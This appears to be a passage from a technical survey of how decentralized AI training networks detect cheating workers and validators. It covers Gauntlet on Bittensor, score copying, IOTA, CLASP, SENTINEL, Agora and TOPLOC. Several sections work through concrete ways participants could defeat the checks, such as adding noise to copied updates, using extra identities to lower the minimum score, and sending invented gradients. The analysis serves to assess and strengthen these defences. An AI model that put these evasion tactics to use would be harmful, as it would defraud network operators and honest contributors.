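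### An update must help most on its own data

If the loss score were the only test, a copier would earn as much as the worker it copied, as it does under the Shapley value. The network therefore assigns each worker its own portion of text every round, which the worker must include in its training. An update improves the model slightly more on the text that produced it than on similar text, an effect that Choi and colleagues' memory test also uses. The validator computes the loss score on the assigned text and on random text. It records +1 if the score on the assigned text is higher and −1 if it is lower, and adds the result to a running average, $\mu$:

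$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}} - \text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results fade. An honest worker's $\mu$ stays above zero. A copied update was computed from another worker's text, so any difference between the copier's two loss scores is due to chance, and its $\mu$ averages zero. The average is also zero for a delta replay or random numbers, so the test doesn't depend on how the worker faked its update.

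The worker's score is $\mu$ times its rating. A new worker starts with a $\mu$ of zero, so a cheat can't get a good score by registering a new identity. The test works only on data that validators can read, such as public web pages.

### Quick checks on timing and synchronisation

Scoring a few workers per round would leave the others unwatched for long periods, so validators run quicker checks on a larger group. They check that an update arrived, that it arrived within the window, and that it has the right format. They also check that the worker is training the current global model. Each worker sends two parameter values from every tensor, meaning every block of the model's parameters. The validator compares these $N$ values with its own:

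$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{worker}}\right|$$

Every parameter moves by the learning rate $\alpha$ each round, so the score roughly measures how many steps separate the two models. A worker fails if its score is above 3. This would happen once it was four rounds behind if every parameter kept moving in the same direction, but only after about 15 rounds if the directions were random, because many steps would cancel.

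Each failed check multiplies the worker's $\mu$ by 0.75. The checks run every round on the 15 top-scoring workers, whose updates go into the average. A top worker that switches off its machine therefore loses about three quarters of its $\mu$ after five rounds.

The synchronisation check catches workers that are absent or out of date, but not idle ones. An idle worker can keep its model current by downloading and applying the public updates, without doing any training.

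### From scores to pay

The network subtracts the lowest score from every worker's score, squares the results, and pays each worker in proportion:

$$\text{pay share}_p = \frac{(\text{score}_p - \min)^2}{\sum_k (\text{score}_k - \min)^2}$$

Lidin and colleagues use squaring to favour one strong worker over many weak ones, because they want a party with ten GPUs to combine them to produce one good update instead of registering ten workers. Suppose the combined worker scores 10 above the minimum, while ten separate workers would each score 1 above it. Without squaring, the party would earn the same either way, but squaring makes its total 100 for the single worker and 10 for the ten.

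Squaring scores discourages a worker from splitting into several identities only if splitting lowers the score enough. Ten identities earn more in total than one if each one's score above the minimum is more than about 32% of the single identity's, because $1/\sqrt{10}$ is about 0.32. For example, the squares of ten scores of 4 total 160, while the square of a single score of 10 is 100. Ratings come from rankings, so a worker with a tenth of the computing power doesn't necessarily have a tenth of the score. In Lidin and colleagues' simulation, a worker with twice the data earned a clearly higher rating, but the simulation didn't compare one large worker with several small ones.

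A party with ten identities could also train one strong update on all ten assigned portions and submit it ten times. Each copy would improve the model more on its assigned text than on random text, because the party trained on that text. If every copy scored 10, the squares would total 1,000. The advantage would be smaller than for a worker that trained only on that portion, but the test checks only whether the advantage exists. Identical uploads are easy to spot, so the party would add noise to the copies. The paper describes no comparison between workers' updates that would catch this.

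Under this formula, the lowest-scoring worker always earns nothing, even when nobody cheats. If three honest workers score 12, 12.5 and 13, subtracting the minimum leaves 0, 0.5 and 1, and they receive 0%, 20% and 80% of the pay. Small differences in hardware or luck can therefore decide who gets paid.

### What a copier still earns

A copier's $\mu$ averages zero but fluctuates. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a copier's $\mu$ is typically about 0.23 above or below zero. If an honest worker passes the test 80% of the time, its $\mu$ averages 0.6.

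A single copier usually has the lowest score and earns nothing. With several copiers, the unluckiest one sets the minimum and the others are paid. Suppose 15 honest workers and ten copiers all have a rating of 20, since a copied update reduces the error as much as the original. Each honest worker has a $\mu$ of 0.6 and a score of 12. The copiers' $\mu$ values are spread evenly from −0.35 to 0.35, so their scores run from −7 to 7. After subtracting −7, each honest worker has 19 and the copiers have between 0 and 14. The ten copiers collect about 11% of the pay. On average, each earns about a fifth as much as an honest worker, without paying for GPU time to train.

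The party behind the copiers can increase their share by lowering the minimum score. It registers one more identity, copies a good update and alters it slightly so that it always does worse on its assigned text than on random text. That identity's $\mu$ falls to −1 and its score to −20. The extra identity earns nothing, but the copiers' share rises to about 21%.

A more careful copier could pass the test by averaging several other workers' updates and adding the result of a little training on its own assigned text. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual updates, so the mixture could reduce the error more than any of the updates it came from. The small amount of training would shift the comparison towards the assigned text, and it would take much less computation than an honest worker's training.

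The copier would have to download the other updates and upload its own before the window closes. Workers could prevent this by publishing fingerprints of their updates before anyone reveals an update, as they do in Verde. This would stop strangers from copying one another, but one party could still share an update among its own identities.

The evidence that the copying test works is thin. Lidin and colleagues simulated three workers. One followed the standard recipe, one trained on 800,000 tokens per round instead of 400,000, and one paused for three rounds, then continued from an outdated model. The rating quickly separated them. None of the three copied, so the simulation tested the loss rating but not $\mu$.

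Copiers also risk only their future pay, because Lidin and colleagues describe a stake for validators but none for workers. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, by Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, describes a system that also pays for measured improvement but requires participants to put up a stake. The system trains small models to detect attacks on financial software. Participants lose their stake if their update does not improve at least one measure of accuracy without lowering the others.

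### Templar-1B and the reported abuses

Templar-1B trained for 20,000 rounds. Validators scored five workers per round, and the 15 top-scoring workers' updates went into the average. According to Bittensor's subnet page, *τemplar*, each round lasted 84 seconds and about 200 GPUs took part.

Lidin and colleagues compared Templar-1B with a model trained centrally by 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per round. Templar-1B improved faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that some of its workers processed more data than the standard script did or tuned their training. The finished models did about equally well on three standard tests. Templar-1B scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, and the centrally trained model scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%.

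These results show that enough workers did real training, but they don't rule out that cheats were paid. Fraboni and colleagues' experiments showed that free-riders can leave a model's final accuracy almost unchanged. Gauntlet also averages only the best updates, so a copier outside the top 15 would take a share of the pay without affecting the model.

Bittensor's page describes three abuses:

- Some workers copied other workers' updates, which the page calls "bucket copying" after the storage buckets that hold them.
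- Some did good work until they had a high rating, then shut off their machines and lived off their reputation.
- On Christmas Day, someone sent an update with very large values and disrupted the whole subnet. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem.

The page doesn't give the number of workers who copied or coasted, or how much they earned. The 2025 paper supports part of the page's account. It lists copying as a problem that results from open storage and describes how a single oversized update could disrupt the average, but it doesn't mention the Christmas attack.

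A top worker that coasts by sending nothing is easy to stop, because at 84 seconds per round it loses three quarters of its $\mu$ in seven minutes. A worker that keeps uploading copied updates passes the quick checks and loses $\mu$ only when a validator scores it, which happens about every 28 minutes with 100 workers and five scored per round. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, its $\mu$ takes more than four and a half hours to fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and its rating may not fall at all.

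The oversized update worked because the network took the sign only after averaging. Suppose 14 workers each submit −0.1 for a parameter and the attacker submits +50. The sum is +48.6, so the parameter moves up. Taking the sign limits how far each parameter moves, but the attacker still controls the direction. In the published algorithm, validators also keep only the sign when they score an update, so multiplying an update by 1,000 doesn't change its loss score. The fix was to rescale every update to the same length before averaging, which gives each of the 15 workers equal weight.

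Some responses to abuse depend on people rather than formulas. *Dealing with Subnet Exploits* describes the policy of Crucible Labs, a company that runs validators on Bittensor. Crucible Labs expects a subnet's owner to investigate evidence of an exploit and to pause registration until the exploit is fixed. During the pause, nobody on the subnet earns anything, including honest workers. If the owner ignores the evidence, Crucible Labs withdraws its support for the subnet.

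### Covenant-72B

The same team, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times larger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each worker needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, a worker trained for 20 minutes, taking 30 local steps, and compressed its update more than 146-fold before uploading it. Exchanging updates took an average of 70 seconds.

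Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looked somewhat old-fashioned in 2026.

The report describes a stricter version of the copying test, in which a worker receives a negative score if its update improves the model more on random text than on its assigned text. In the 2025 formula, one such result only lowers the running average. The report gives no pay formula, so the effect depends on what the network does with negative scores. If it still subtracts the lowest score, negative scores lower that minimum and help every copier above it. If it stops subtracting the minimum and pays nothing to workers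 with negative scores, the ten copiers in the earlier example collect about 4% of the pay instead of 11%, which goes to the half that avoid negative scores by chance.

The network used at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates and the network used 16.9, rejecting about 7.5 per round. It rejected some while it still had room for more, which suggests that the checks had an effect. Lidin and colleagues say that rejected updates included ones that failed checks or looked copied, but they don't say how many were copies.

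At least 70 worker identities contributed during the run. The report calls this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one party can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants. Each honest worker needs eight expensive GPUs, which discourages a party from running many of them, but copying another worker's updates doesn't require those GPUs.

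### Validators that copy scores

Validators on Bittensor can copy one another's scores instead of checking the workers themselves. The network combines the scores of several validators, weighted by stake, and pays a validator more when its scores are close to the consensus. Agreement usually comes from honest checking, but it can also come from copying. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, proves under simplifying assumptions that a validator maximises its pay for a round by reporting exactly the consensus.

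Validators' scores on Bittensor were public, so a validator could wait for the others to submit theirs, then submit the stake-weighted median as its own. An honest validator's measurements are noisy, so its scores differ slightly from the consensus. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators copied scores this way and earned more per token staked than any honest validator. If most validators copied, a few honest ones would do all the checking, and a cheating worker would have to fool only them.

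The working paper's remedy is a commit-reveal scheme:

1. Each validator scores the workers, adds a random number and publishes a fingerprint of the two together.
2. After the deadline for fingerprints, each validator reveals its scores and the random number.
3. The network accepts the scores if they match the fingerprint. Otherwise, it keeps the validator's previous scores.

Without the random number, identical scores would produce identical fingerprints, and a copier could recognise a fingerprint from an earlier round and look up the scores behind it. Bittensor's current version encrypts the scores so that they unlock automatically after a set time. The default delay is about 72 minutes, and a subnet's owner can extend it to up to five days.

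Copiers then have only old scores to copy. To test whether this makes copying unprofitable, Opentensor simulated a copier with 5% of the stake, using about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. In 20 subnets, a delay of 1.2 to 22.8 hours, depending on the subnet, was enough to reduce the copier's return below that of the median validator. In the other ten, the copier still earned a higher return than the median validator with a delay of almost a day.

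Copying remained worthwhile even in the 20 subnets where the delay helped. A participant that gives up validating can stake its tokens with an honest validator, which keeps 18% of the earnings by default, leaving the participant 82% of the median return. Copying returned more than that in all 30 subnets. A longer delay also makes new workers wait longer for validators' scores, so the network may remove them before they have earned a good score.

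In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a stake management company that called the difference in returns between copiers and other validators negligible. The company credited newer versions of the network's defences and its choice of validators. But a copier that earns the same as an honest validator still saves the cost of checking.

Bittensor's documentation also acknowledges that the delay works only if the ranking of workers changes in the meantime. This is a particular problem for Gauntlet, because it smooths ratings and $\mu$ over many rounds to protect honest workers from bad luck. In Templar-1B, 72 minutes was about 51 rounds. With 100 workers, validators would have scored each one two or three times during the delay. In Covenant-72B, the same delay was only three or four rounds. An hour-old copy of the scores would therefore usually be close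 to the current ones, apart from workers that had just failed a check.

Opentensor suggests two other remedies. Validators could occasionally receive test cases with known answers, with a penalty that grows as the tests become rarer. A coordinator can use false submissions in a similar way to catch lazy validators in Proof-of-Learning. Validators could also earn money for agreeing with one another more than chance would predict, as workers do in Witt and colleagues' scheme. Opentensor leaves the test cases to future work.

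Copied scores distort pay more than they distort the model. In Templar-1B, the validator with the most stake supplied the official copy of the model and the list of the 15 workers whose updates counted. Other validators that copied scores therefore couldn't put a bad update into the model, but the run depended on that one validator being honest and doing its own checking.

### After Covenant left Bittensor

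During the Covenant-72B run, the subnet burned (destroyed instead of paying out) half of the tokens meant for workers. After the run, it burned 95%, and 100% whenever it detected cheating, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. The remaining tokens went to the winner of a contest called Crusades, in which participants submitted a training program and validators ran it on standard hardware to measure how efficiently it used the GPUs. Validators therefore didn't have to trust workers' claims about their training, but participants still exploited the contest and "broke" its first version within a day, by Covenant's own account in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*.

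Covenant also said the 72-billion-parameter run had exposed a limit of Gauntlet. Once workers had paid for their GPUs, they had little room left to improve their training, and performance stopped rising the way it had in smaller runs.

In April 2026, Covenant left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it was false, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*. Covenant had already finished Covenant-72B and released it under an open licence, so the departure didn't affect the model. According to IQ.wiki, Covenant is building its own network for renting computing power. Some of the people who had worked on distributed training around Templar moved to Pylon, a network run by OpenAgents, according to the company's *OAPN #3 — Templar Merge*.

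Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and a co-author of the 2025 paper, restarted the subnet under the name Teutonic and replaced Gauntlet. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) quotes him saying that he wrote the original mechanism and considers it too limited because it forced every worker onto the same hardware. Teutonic began on 13 April 2026 with a 0.9-billion-parameter model. Participants submit whole models, and validators measure each model's error on 10,000 samples. The model with the lowest error receives the subnet's entire payout until another model beats it. Steeves wants to use this contest to train a trillion-parameter model.

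The contest removes several of the false claims that Gauntlet has to detect. An exact copy of the winning model only ties with it, and extra identities earn nothing unless one of them wins. Participants don't have to prove they trained, because only the model's error counts. But a participant that starts from the current winner's model and improves it slightly collects all the pay, including the reward for work that earlier winners did. Losers aren't paid for their training, and it doesn't go into the model. In the first 372 evaluations, the winner changed 11 times, so the challenger earned nothing in about 97% of them.

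## IOTA and SENTINEL: checking workers that hold only part of a model

Well before Teutonic, Bittensor had a contest between whole models on its subnet 9, which the company Macrocosmos operated. Participants trained language models on their own machines, published them and competed for nearly the whole payout. *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024) reported that this produced models with 700 million and 7 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, two older models of similar size. Macrocosmos later replaced the contest with a system in which many workers train one model together and each holds only a few of its layers. This system needed new ways to detect cheating.

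### The contest on subnet 9

Validators compared every pair of models on random samples of public web text and gave about 96% of the payout weight to the best model. Participants had to publish their models to get paid, so anyone could download the leading model, change it slightly and submit it as new. The scoring rule therefore gave the older model in each pair a small advantage. With a 1% advantage, a leading model with an error of 10 is scored as 9.9, so it beats a copy with an error of 9.95.

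The rule did not stop participants from hoarding models. In *Subnet 9 IOTA*, Macrocosmos blames this on the winner-takes-all payout. A leader that already collects nearly all the money gains little by publishing a better model and gives rivals a better starting point, so it can keep the improvement until somebody overtakes it. The contest also limited the size of the model, because every participant had to fit all of it on its own hardware.

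### Splitting a model between workers

In pipeline training, each worker holds a few consecutive layers, which form one stage of the model. A worker applies its layers to a batch of text and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to a worker in the next stage. The last stage calculates the error. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each worker uses them to update its layers. Several workers usually hold copies of the same stage, process different batches and average their weights from time to time.

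Suppose workers A, B and C hold one stage each, and each stage only multiplies its input by one weight. The weights are 3, 0.5 and 4, the input is 2, and the correct answer is 10.

1. A sends 6 to B, B sends 3 to C, and C's result is 12, which is 2 too high.
2. For the squared error, the gradient at C's output is 4. C multiplies it by its input to get the gradient for its own weight, 12, and by its weight to get the gradient it sends back to B, 16.
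3. B calculates 96 for its own weight and sends 8 back to A, which calculates 16 for its weight.

If B is idle and sends zeros in both directions, C's input is 0, so the gradient for C's weight is 0. A also receives a gradient of 0. B has stopped both honest workers from learning from this batch, and C outputs the wrong answer.

Gauntlet can score an update by adding it to the whole model and measuring the error. In pipeline training, B's update covers only B's layers, and B calculated it from numbers that A and C supplied, so any of the three could have caused a poor update. To test B's update, a validator would also need to hold all the other stages, but pipeline training is meant for models too large for one participant's machine.

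### Secret audits in IOTA

IOTA, the system that replaced the contest in June 2025, relies mainly on reruns to check workers. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator that assigns each worker to a layer, with workers passing activations and gradients through shared storage. A validator picks a worker at random, repeats part of its training and compares the activations by cosine similarity. The worker doesn't know when a validator is following it. As in Verde, workers can't choose their own training recipe.

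A worker's score for each stretch of training that a validator checks is the number of backward passes the worker completed correctly. The score keeps its full value for a fixed time and then drops to zero. Because unchecked stretches earn nothing, this scheme can meet the audit condition from the first section without a stake. Suppose pay averages 10 per stretch, training costs 6, and validators check one stretch in ten, so each checked stretch pays 100. A worker that skips a stretch saves 6 but gives up a one-in-ten chance of earning 100, which is worth 10. If validators check only one stretch in a hundred, each checked stretch pays 1,000 and the expected loss is still 10.

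Rarer checks make pay depend more on luck. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 Validating*, which sets out the rules at launch, a validator could take up to an hour to repeat one worker's stretch of work. Suppose ten validators each check one of 50 workers at random every hour, and a score lasts ten hours. Each worker gets two checks in that time on average, but about 13% get none and have no score. Longer-lasting scores would reduce this problem but would also let bad workers stay on the network longer. Quinque and colleagues' simulations suggest that workers will probably need to synchronise several times an hour for scores to expire within ten hours.

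The audit also has to tolerate small differences, which an idle worker may be able to exploit. Language models have shortcut connections, so a layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If a layer turns the activations (3, 4) into (4, 4), the unchanged input has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the correct output. A worker that skips its layers and passes on its input might therefore come close enough. Under the launch rules, the validator checked the activations and then compared its own weights and optimiser state, the running record of recent gradients, with what the worker had uploaded. This second comparison would make skipping layers harder to hide, because an idle worker's weights would differ little from the validator's after an hour, but its record of gradients would be out of date.

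### Averaging every slice twice

Workers that hold the same layers have to average their weights regularly, and in IOTA they do the averaging themselves. For $N$ workers, the system cuts the weights into $N(N-1)/2$ slices and assigns each slice to a different pair. Both members download every worker's version of the slice, average them and upload their results, which should match.

With 50 workers there are 1,225 slices. Each worker averages 49 of them and shares a different one with each other worker. In total, a worker transfers about 4.04 times the size of its weights, compared with 3.02 times if only one worker averaged each slice.

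The duplication also protects the averages when workers drop out, because a slice is lost only if both members of its pair fail. If $k$ of the $N$ workers fail, the share of slices that survives is

$$1-\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With five failures among 50 workers, 99.2% of the slices survive. The formula printed in Quinque and colleagues' paper gives 0.8% because it calculates the share that fails, but their text uses the correct figures for small numbers of failures. They consider the system tolerant of failure rates up to 35%, assuming that training needs about 90% of the slices. By the corrected formula, only 90.2% of the slices survive already at 16 failures among 50 workers, or 32%.

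Cheats are harder to deal with than dropouts, because when two results differ, the coordinator can't tell from them which one is false. It has to look at how often each worker agrees with all its partners. If ten of the 50 workers invent their averages independently, an honest worker agrees with 39 of its 49 partners and a cheat agrees with none. The ten cheats are clearly visible in Quinque and colleagues' simulation of this case.

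They also argue that workers can't collude because each one knows only its own slices, but two workers controlled by the same party can compare their lists, find the one slice they share and submit the same false average for it. A party with ten of the 50 identities controls both copies of 45 slices, or 3.7% of the weights.

Matching averages also don't show that any worker trained. If a worker uploads weights it never changed, every pair will still average them correctly and the results will agree.

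### CLASP: blaming the path with the high error

Quinque and colleagues propose another check, CLASP, which needs no reruns. The coordinator sends each sample of text along a random path, through one worker per layer, and records the path and the final error. It then averages the errors of all the samples that passed through each worker:

$$\bar\ell_i=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k\in S_i}\ell_k$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of samples that worker $i$ processed and $\ell_k$ is the error on sample $k$. A worker whose average error is unusually high is a suspect. The idea comes from the Shapley value, but CLASP takes far less computation because it only sorts results that training has already produced.

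To test CLASP, Quinque and colleagues simulated error values without training a model. Their network had five layers of five workers. The error on a sample averaged 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a cheat on the path raised both numbers by 10%. A single cheat should therefore average about 4.95. Honest workers in other layers share a path with the cheat on a fifth of their samples, so they would average 4.59. Honest workers in the cheat's own layer never share a path with it, so they would stay at 4.50 and look better than everyone else. The simulation showed both effects.

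A cheat that adds 0.45 to the error is easy to find, because a single sample already puts it more than two standard deviations above normal. Suppose a more careful cheat adds only 0.02. After $n$ samples, chance still moves a worker's average by about $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error. The cheat stands out by two standard errors when

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad n = 400$$

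With five workers per layer, 400 samples for each worker means only 2,000 for the whole network. But two standard errors is weak evidence when the coordinator checks 25 workers at once, because it would accuse at least one honest worker more than 40% of the time. Requiring four standard errors would nearly eliminate these accusations but take 1,600 samples per worker. Real errors also fall as training proceeds, so the coordinator has to compare workers over the same period.

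CLASP can't identify the cheating workers if one party controls a whole layer, because every sample then passes through one of them and all 25 averages rise by the same amount. The method also depends on the workers in the last layer, who calculate the errors and could report false ones to protect themselves. Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having those workers submit enough of the model's output for validators to recalculate the error.

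### How IOTA scores workers now

The first release did not include CLASP, which was promised "soon" in the launch rules. CLASP and reruns are both absent from the current rules in Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*. Validators now judge workers by their forward-pass activations. They check whether these are consistent from step to step, resemble those of other workers on the same layer, have the structure that real training produces, and contain repetition that suggests faking. A worker's pay depends on its share of all scores in the run over roughly the past day.

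These checks take less computation than repeating an hour of training, but they don't directly test the backward pass. In 2025 IOTA paid workers per verified backward pass, but its current rules explicitly exclude backward work from the score. A worker could do the forward pass honestly, which takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, and send back invented gradients. It could still pass the listed checks, at least until its outdated layers began to affect its activations. Regular averaging with honest workers would delay this effect. Comparison with peers also requires an honest majority on each layer.

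The operator can adjust a worker's pay with an individual multiplier, remove a worker by hand or ban everything that one participant runs. Automatic removal is optional. One available policy removes the lowest-scoring workers on a layer after every epoch, however good their scores are, so it removes honest workers if nobody cheats. IOTA runs now also use GPUs that Macrocosmos buys itself. The company's *Auditor Payout System* lets the public see why it bought or dropped each GPU, but doesn't check any worker's training.

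### SENTINEL: trusted machines between the stages

Pluralis Research, which also develops pipeline training over the internet, built a detector that examines gradients as well as activations. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system, in which all messages between stages pass through trusted machines called verifiers. The verifiers don't repeat any training, so they can run on CPUs alone.

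A verifier keeps a moving average of the activations from each stage, and another of the gradients. With a decay rate of 0.9, each new step contributes a tenth of the average. The verifier compares each worker's message with the average from the previous step using four distance measures, including the average difference between the numbers and the share of them with the opposite sign. It sets the normal range for each measure from recent honest messages. If the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with a median of 0.5, any distance of 0.8 or more, or of 0.2 or less, is suspicious with the standard multiplier of 1.5. A worker that returns the moving average would also fail, because its distance is zero. The verifier adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms low.

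A false message from an early stage also distorts the work of every honest worker after it. So when a verifier flags a message, it signals later verifiers not to penalize their own workers for that batch. A verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a message is extremely far off. After 100 consecutive clean steps, it removes one violation from the worker's count. A worker could therefore fake about one step in a hundred indefinitely, but this would save it very little work.

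Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Two workers in each stage were cheats, and a quarter of the cheats were active at a time. The researchers tried seven types of attack, some at several strengths, on activations and gradients. Without cheating, the model's final error was 3.82.

| What the cheats sent | Error without SENTINEL | Error with SENTINEL | F1 |
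|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 1.00 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 0.94 |
| Gradients of zero | 3.94 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| Real gradients with 10% of the signs flipped | 3.99 | 3.98 | 0.00 |
| Real gradients, all reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0.00 |

The first two rows show that a few idle workers sending zeros ruined training in a pipeline. In Fraboni and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a model tolerated free-riders that claimed nine tenths of the data.

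SENTINEL's F1 score was above 0.90 for 16 of the 24 attacks in the paper's main table, although in the paper's summary the scores are given as consistently above 0.90. It missed four attacks entirely, all of which used reversed or partly flipped gradients. These misses matter less for free-riding than for sabotage, since a worker has to calculate the real gradient before it can flip its signs. In this test, SENTINEL scored at least 0.94 on all the fakes that save computation, such as zeros, ones, random numbers and old messages.

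Results were weaker in harder tests. When three of the eight workers in each stage cheated in different ways, F1 was between 0.87 and 0.90 on three datasets. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 workers, SENTINEL caught every worker that replayed old activations but banned five honest workers for every three cheating workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not retuned the detector for this model. In the largest test, a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 workers, F1 was 0.80 and the final error was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without attacks.

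The researchers also tested a cheating worker that knows how SENTINEL works. It keeps its own moving average and sends a slightly outdated copy of it with added noise, shifted towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught it every time. A free-rider has no target, so it could leave out the shift, which should make its messages look more normal. The seven attack types also don't include passing the input on unchanged, the shortcut that could come close to the right answer in an IOTA audit.

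SENTINEL needs an honest majority in every stage, and small stages make that hard to ensure. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment of $d$ workers to each of $p$ stages provides one, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if the number of cheats is at most

$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

For 16 stages of 100 workers and 95% confidence, this allows 528 cheats among 1,600 workers. For the 16 stages of eight workers in the main experiment, the result is negative, so the proof gives no guarantee. If 32 of those 128 workers were cheats and the coordinator placed them at random, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one stage had four or more cheats. The experiment avoided this by putting exactly two cheats in each stage.

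The detector also needs honest workers for about the first 1,000 steps, while it learns what is normal, and in the first and last stages throughout training. Cheats that act together are harder to find, and false accusations rose sharply once more than about 60% of the cheats attacked at the same time.

### What Agora does about unverified work

In July 2026 Pluralis described a public training run on this kind of network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The model's training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

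Agora's main protection is to screen machines before they join. A central service, the Authorizer, checks a machine's memory and connection, the identity of its owner, and whether the machine is running an unmodified copy of Agora's program. It then issues a signed credential that other machines can verify. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator can exclude a misbehaving worker by refusing to renew it.

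Pluralis also keeps the most sensitive jobs for itself. It runs the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, and outsiders can hold only the middle ones. Outsiders send in their weights for averaging, but only Pluralis machines calculate the averages, so a contributor can't falsify a slice of the average as it could in IOTA.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine has joined, the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that it is doing what it joined to do. The operator sees the entries that machines post in a shared directory and the measurements they send about themselves, such as GPU use. It accepts reports of training progress only from the machines that route batches between stages, and checks their signatures. This stops other workers from forging the run's progress, but doesn't prove that a given worker trained its layers.

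Some safeguards run inside the program on the contributor's own computer, such as a rule that shuts a worker down if it misses two of its last three averaging rounds. An owner who altered the program after admission could remove that rule. The program also reports how many samples the worker has processed, and this number sets the worker's weight in the average, much as declared dataset size does in federated averaging. The operator could check the number against the routing machines' records of the batches they sent to each worker.

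A modified program could also answer every request correctly but skip calculating its own weight changes. In Agora, a worker does four roughly equal pieces of work per batch: a forward pass, a repeat of that pass when the gradients arrive, the gradient it sends back, and the gradient for its own weights. Skipping the last would save about a quarter of the computation. Averaging would keep the worker's layers close to everyone else's, so its messages would look normal even to SENTINEL's verifiers. Submitting unchanged weights would slow its stage's training, just as a free-rider slows federated learning by returning the global model unchanged.

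## False claims in distributed reinforcement learning

In distributed reinforcement learning, workers generate text instead of calculating changes to a model's weights, as they do in the systems described so far. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt (called a rollout), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Workers generate rollouts with a copy of the current model and upload them to a trainer, usually a trusted cluster, which uses them to update the weights.

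Generating the rollouts takes most of the computing power. In the run described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming tasks. Anyone could join as a worker, and the workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more compute on balance than pre-training, much of it for rollouts.

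A worker paid for rollouts can make several false claims:

- A cheaper model. The worker uses a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores its numbers with fewer digits.
- An outdated model. This saves a download. In INTELLECT-2, each new version was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers.
- A replay. The worker resubmits rollouts from an earlier round.
- Easy tasks. The worker picks tasks with short answers, or ones it has already solved.
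- Prewritten text. The worker submits text that the model didn't generate.

Validators have one advantage over a hospital consortium. The tasks aren't private, so a validator can look at everything the worker had.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

INTELLECT-2 relied on TOPLOC, a method that Prime Intellect developed, to check which model a worker used. TOPLOC uses the model's last-layer activations, which are a few thousand numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

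1. For every 32 tokens it generates, the worker finds the 128 largest activations and notes their positions and values.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends the coefficients along with the text.
3. The validator runs the approved model once over the finished text and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It evaluates the polynomial at those positions and accepts the text if the results are close enough to its own values.

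With two activations instead of 128, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest values are 11 at position 3 and 15 at position 5, the worker sends the coefficients of $y = 2x + 5$. A validator that finds 11 and 15.01 at the same positions accepts. If the worker used another model, the validator might find its largest values at positions 4 and 9, where the line gives 13 and 23. The validator's values would almost certainly not match these.

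The fingerprint takes about 256 bytes for every 32 tokens. For a model with 4,096 activations per token at 16-bit precision, sending all the activations for those 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes, or 1,000 times as much. Producing the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%.

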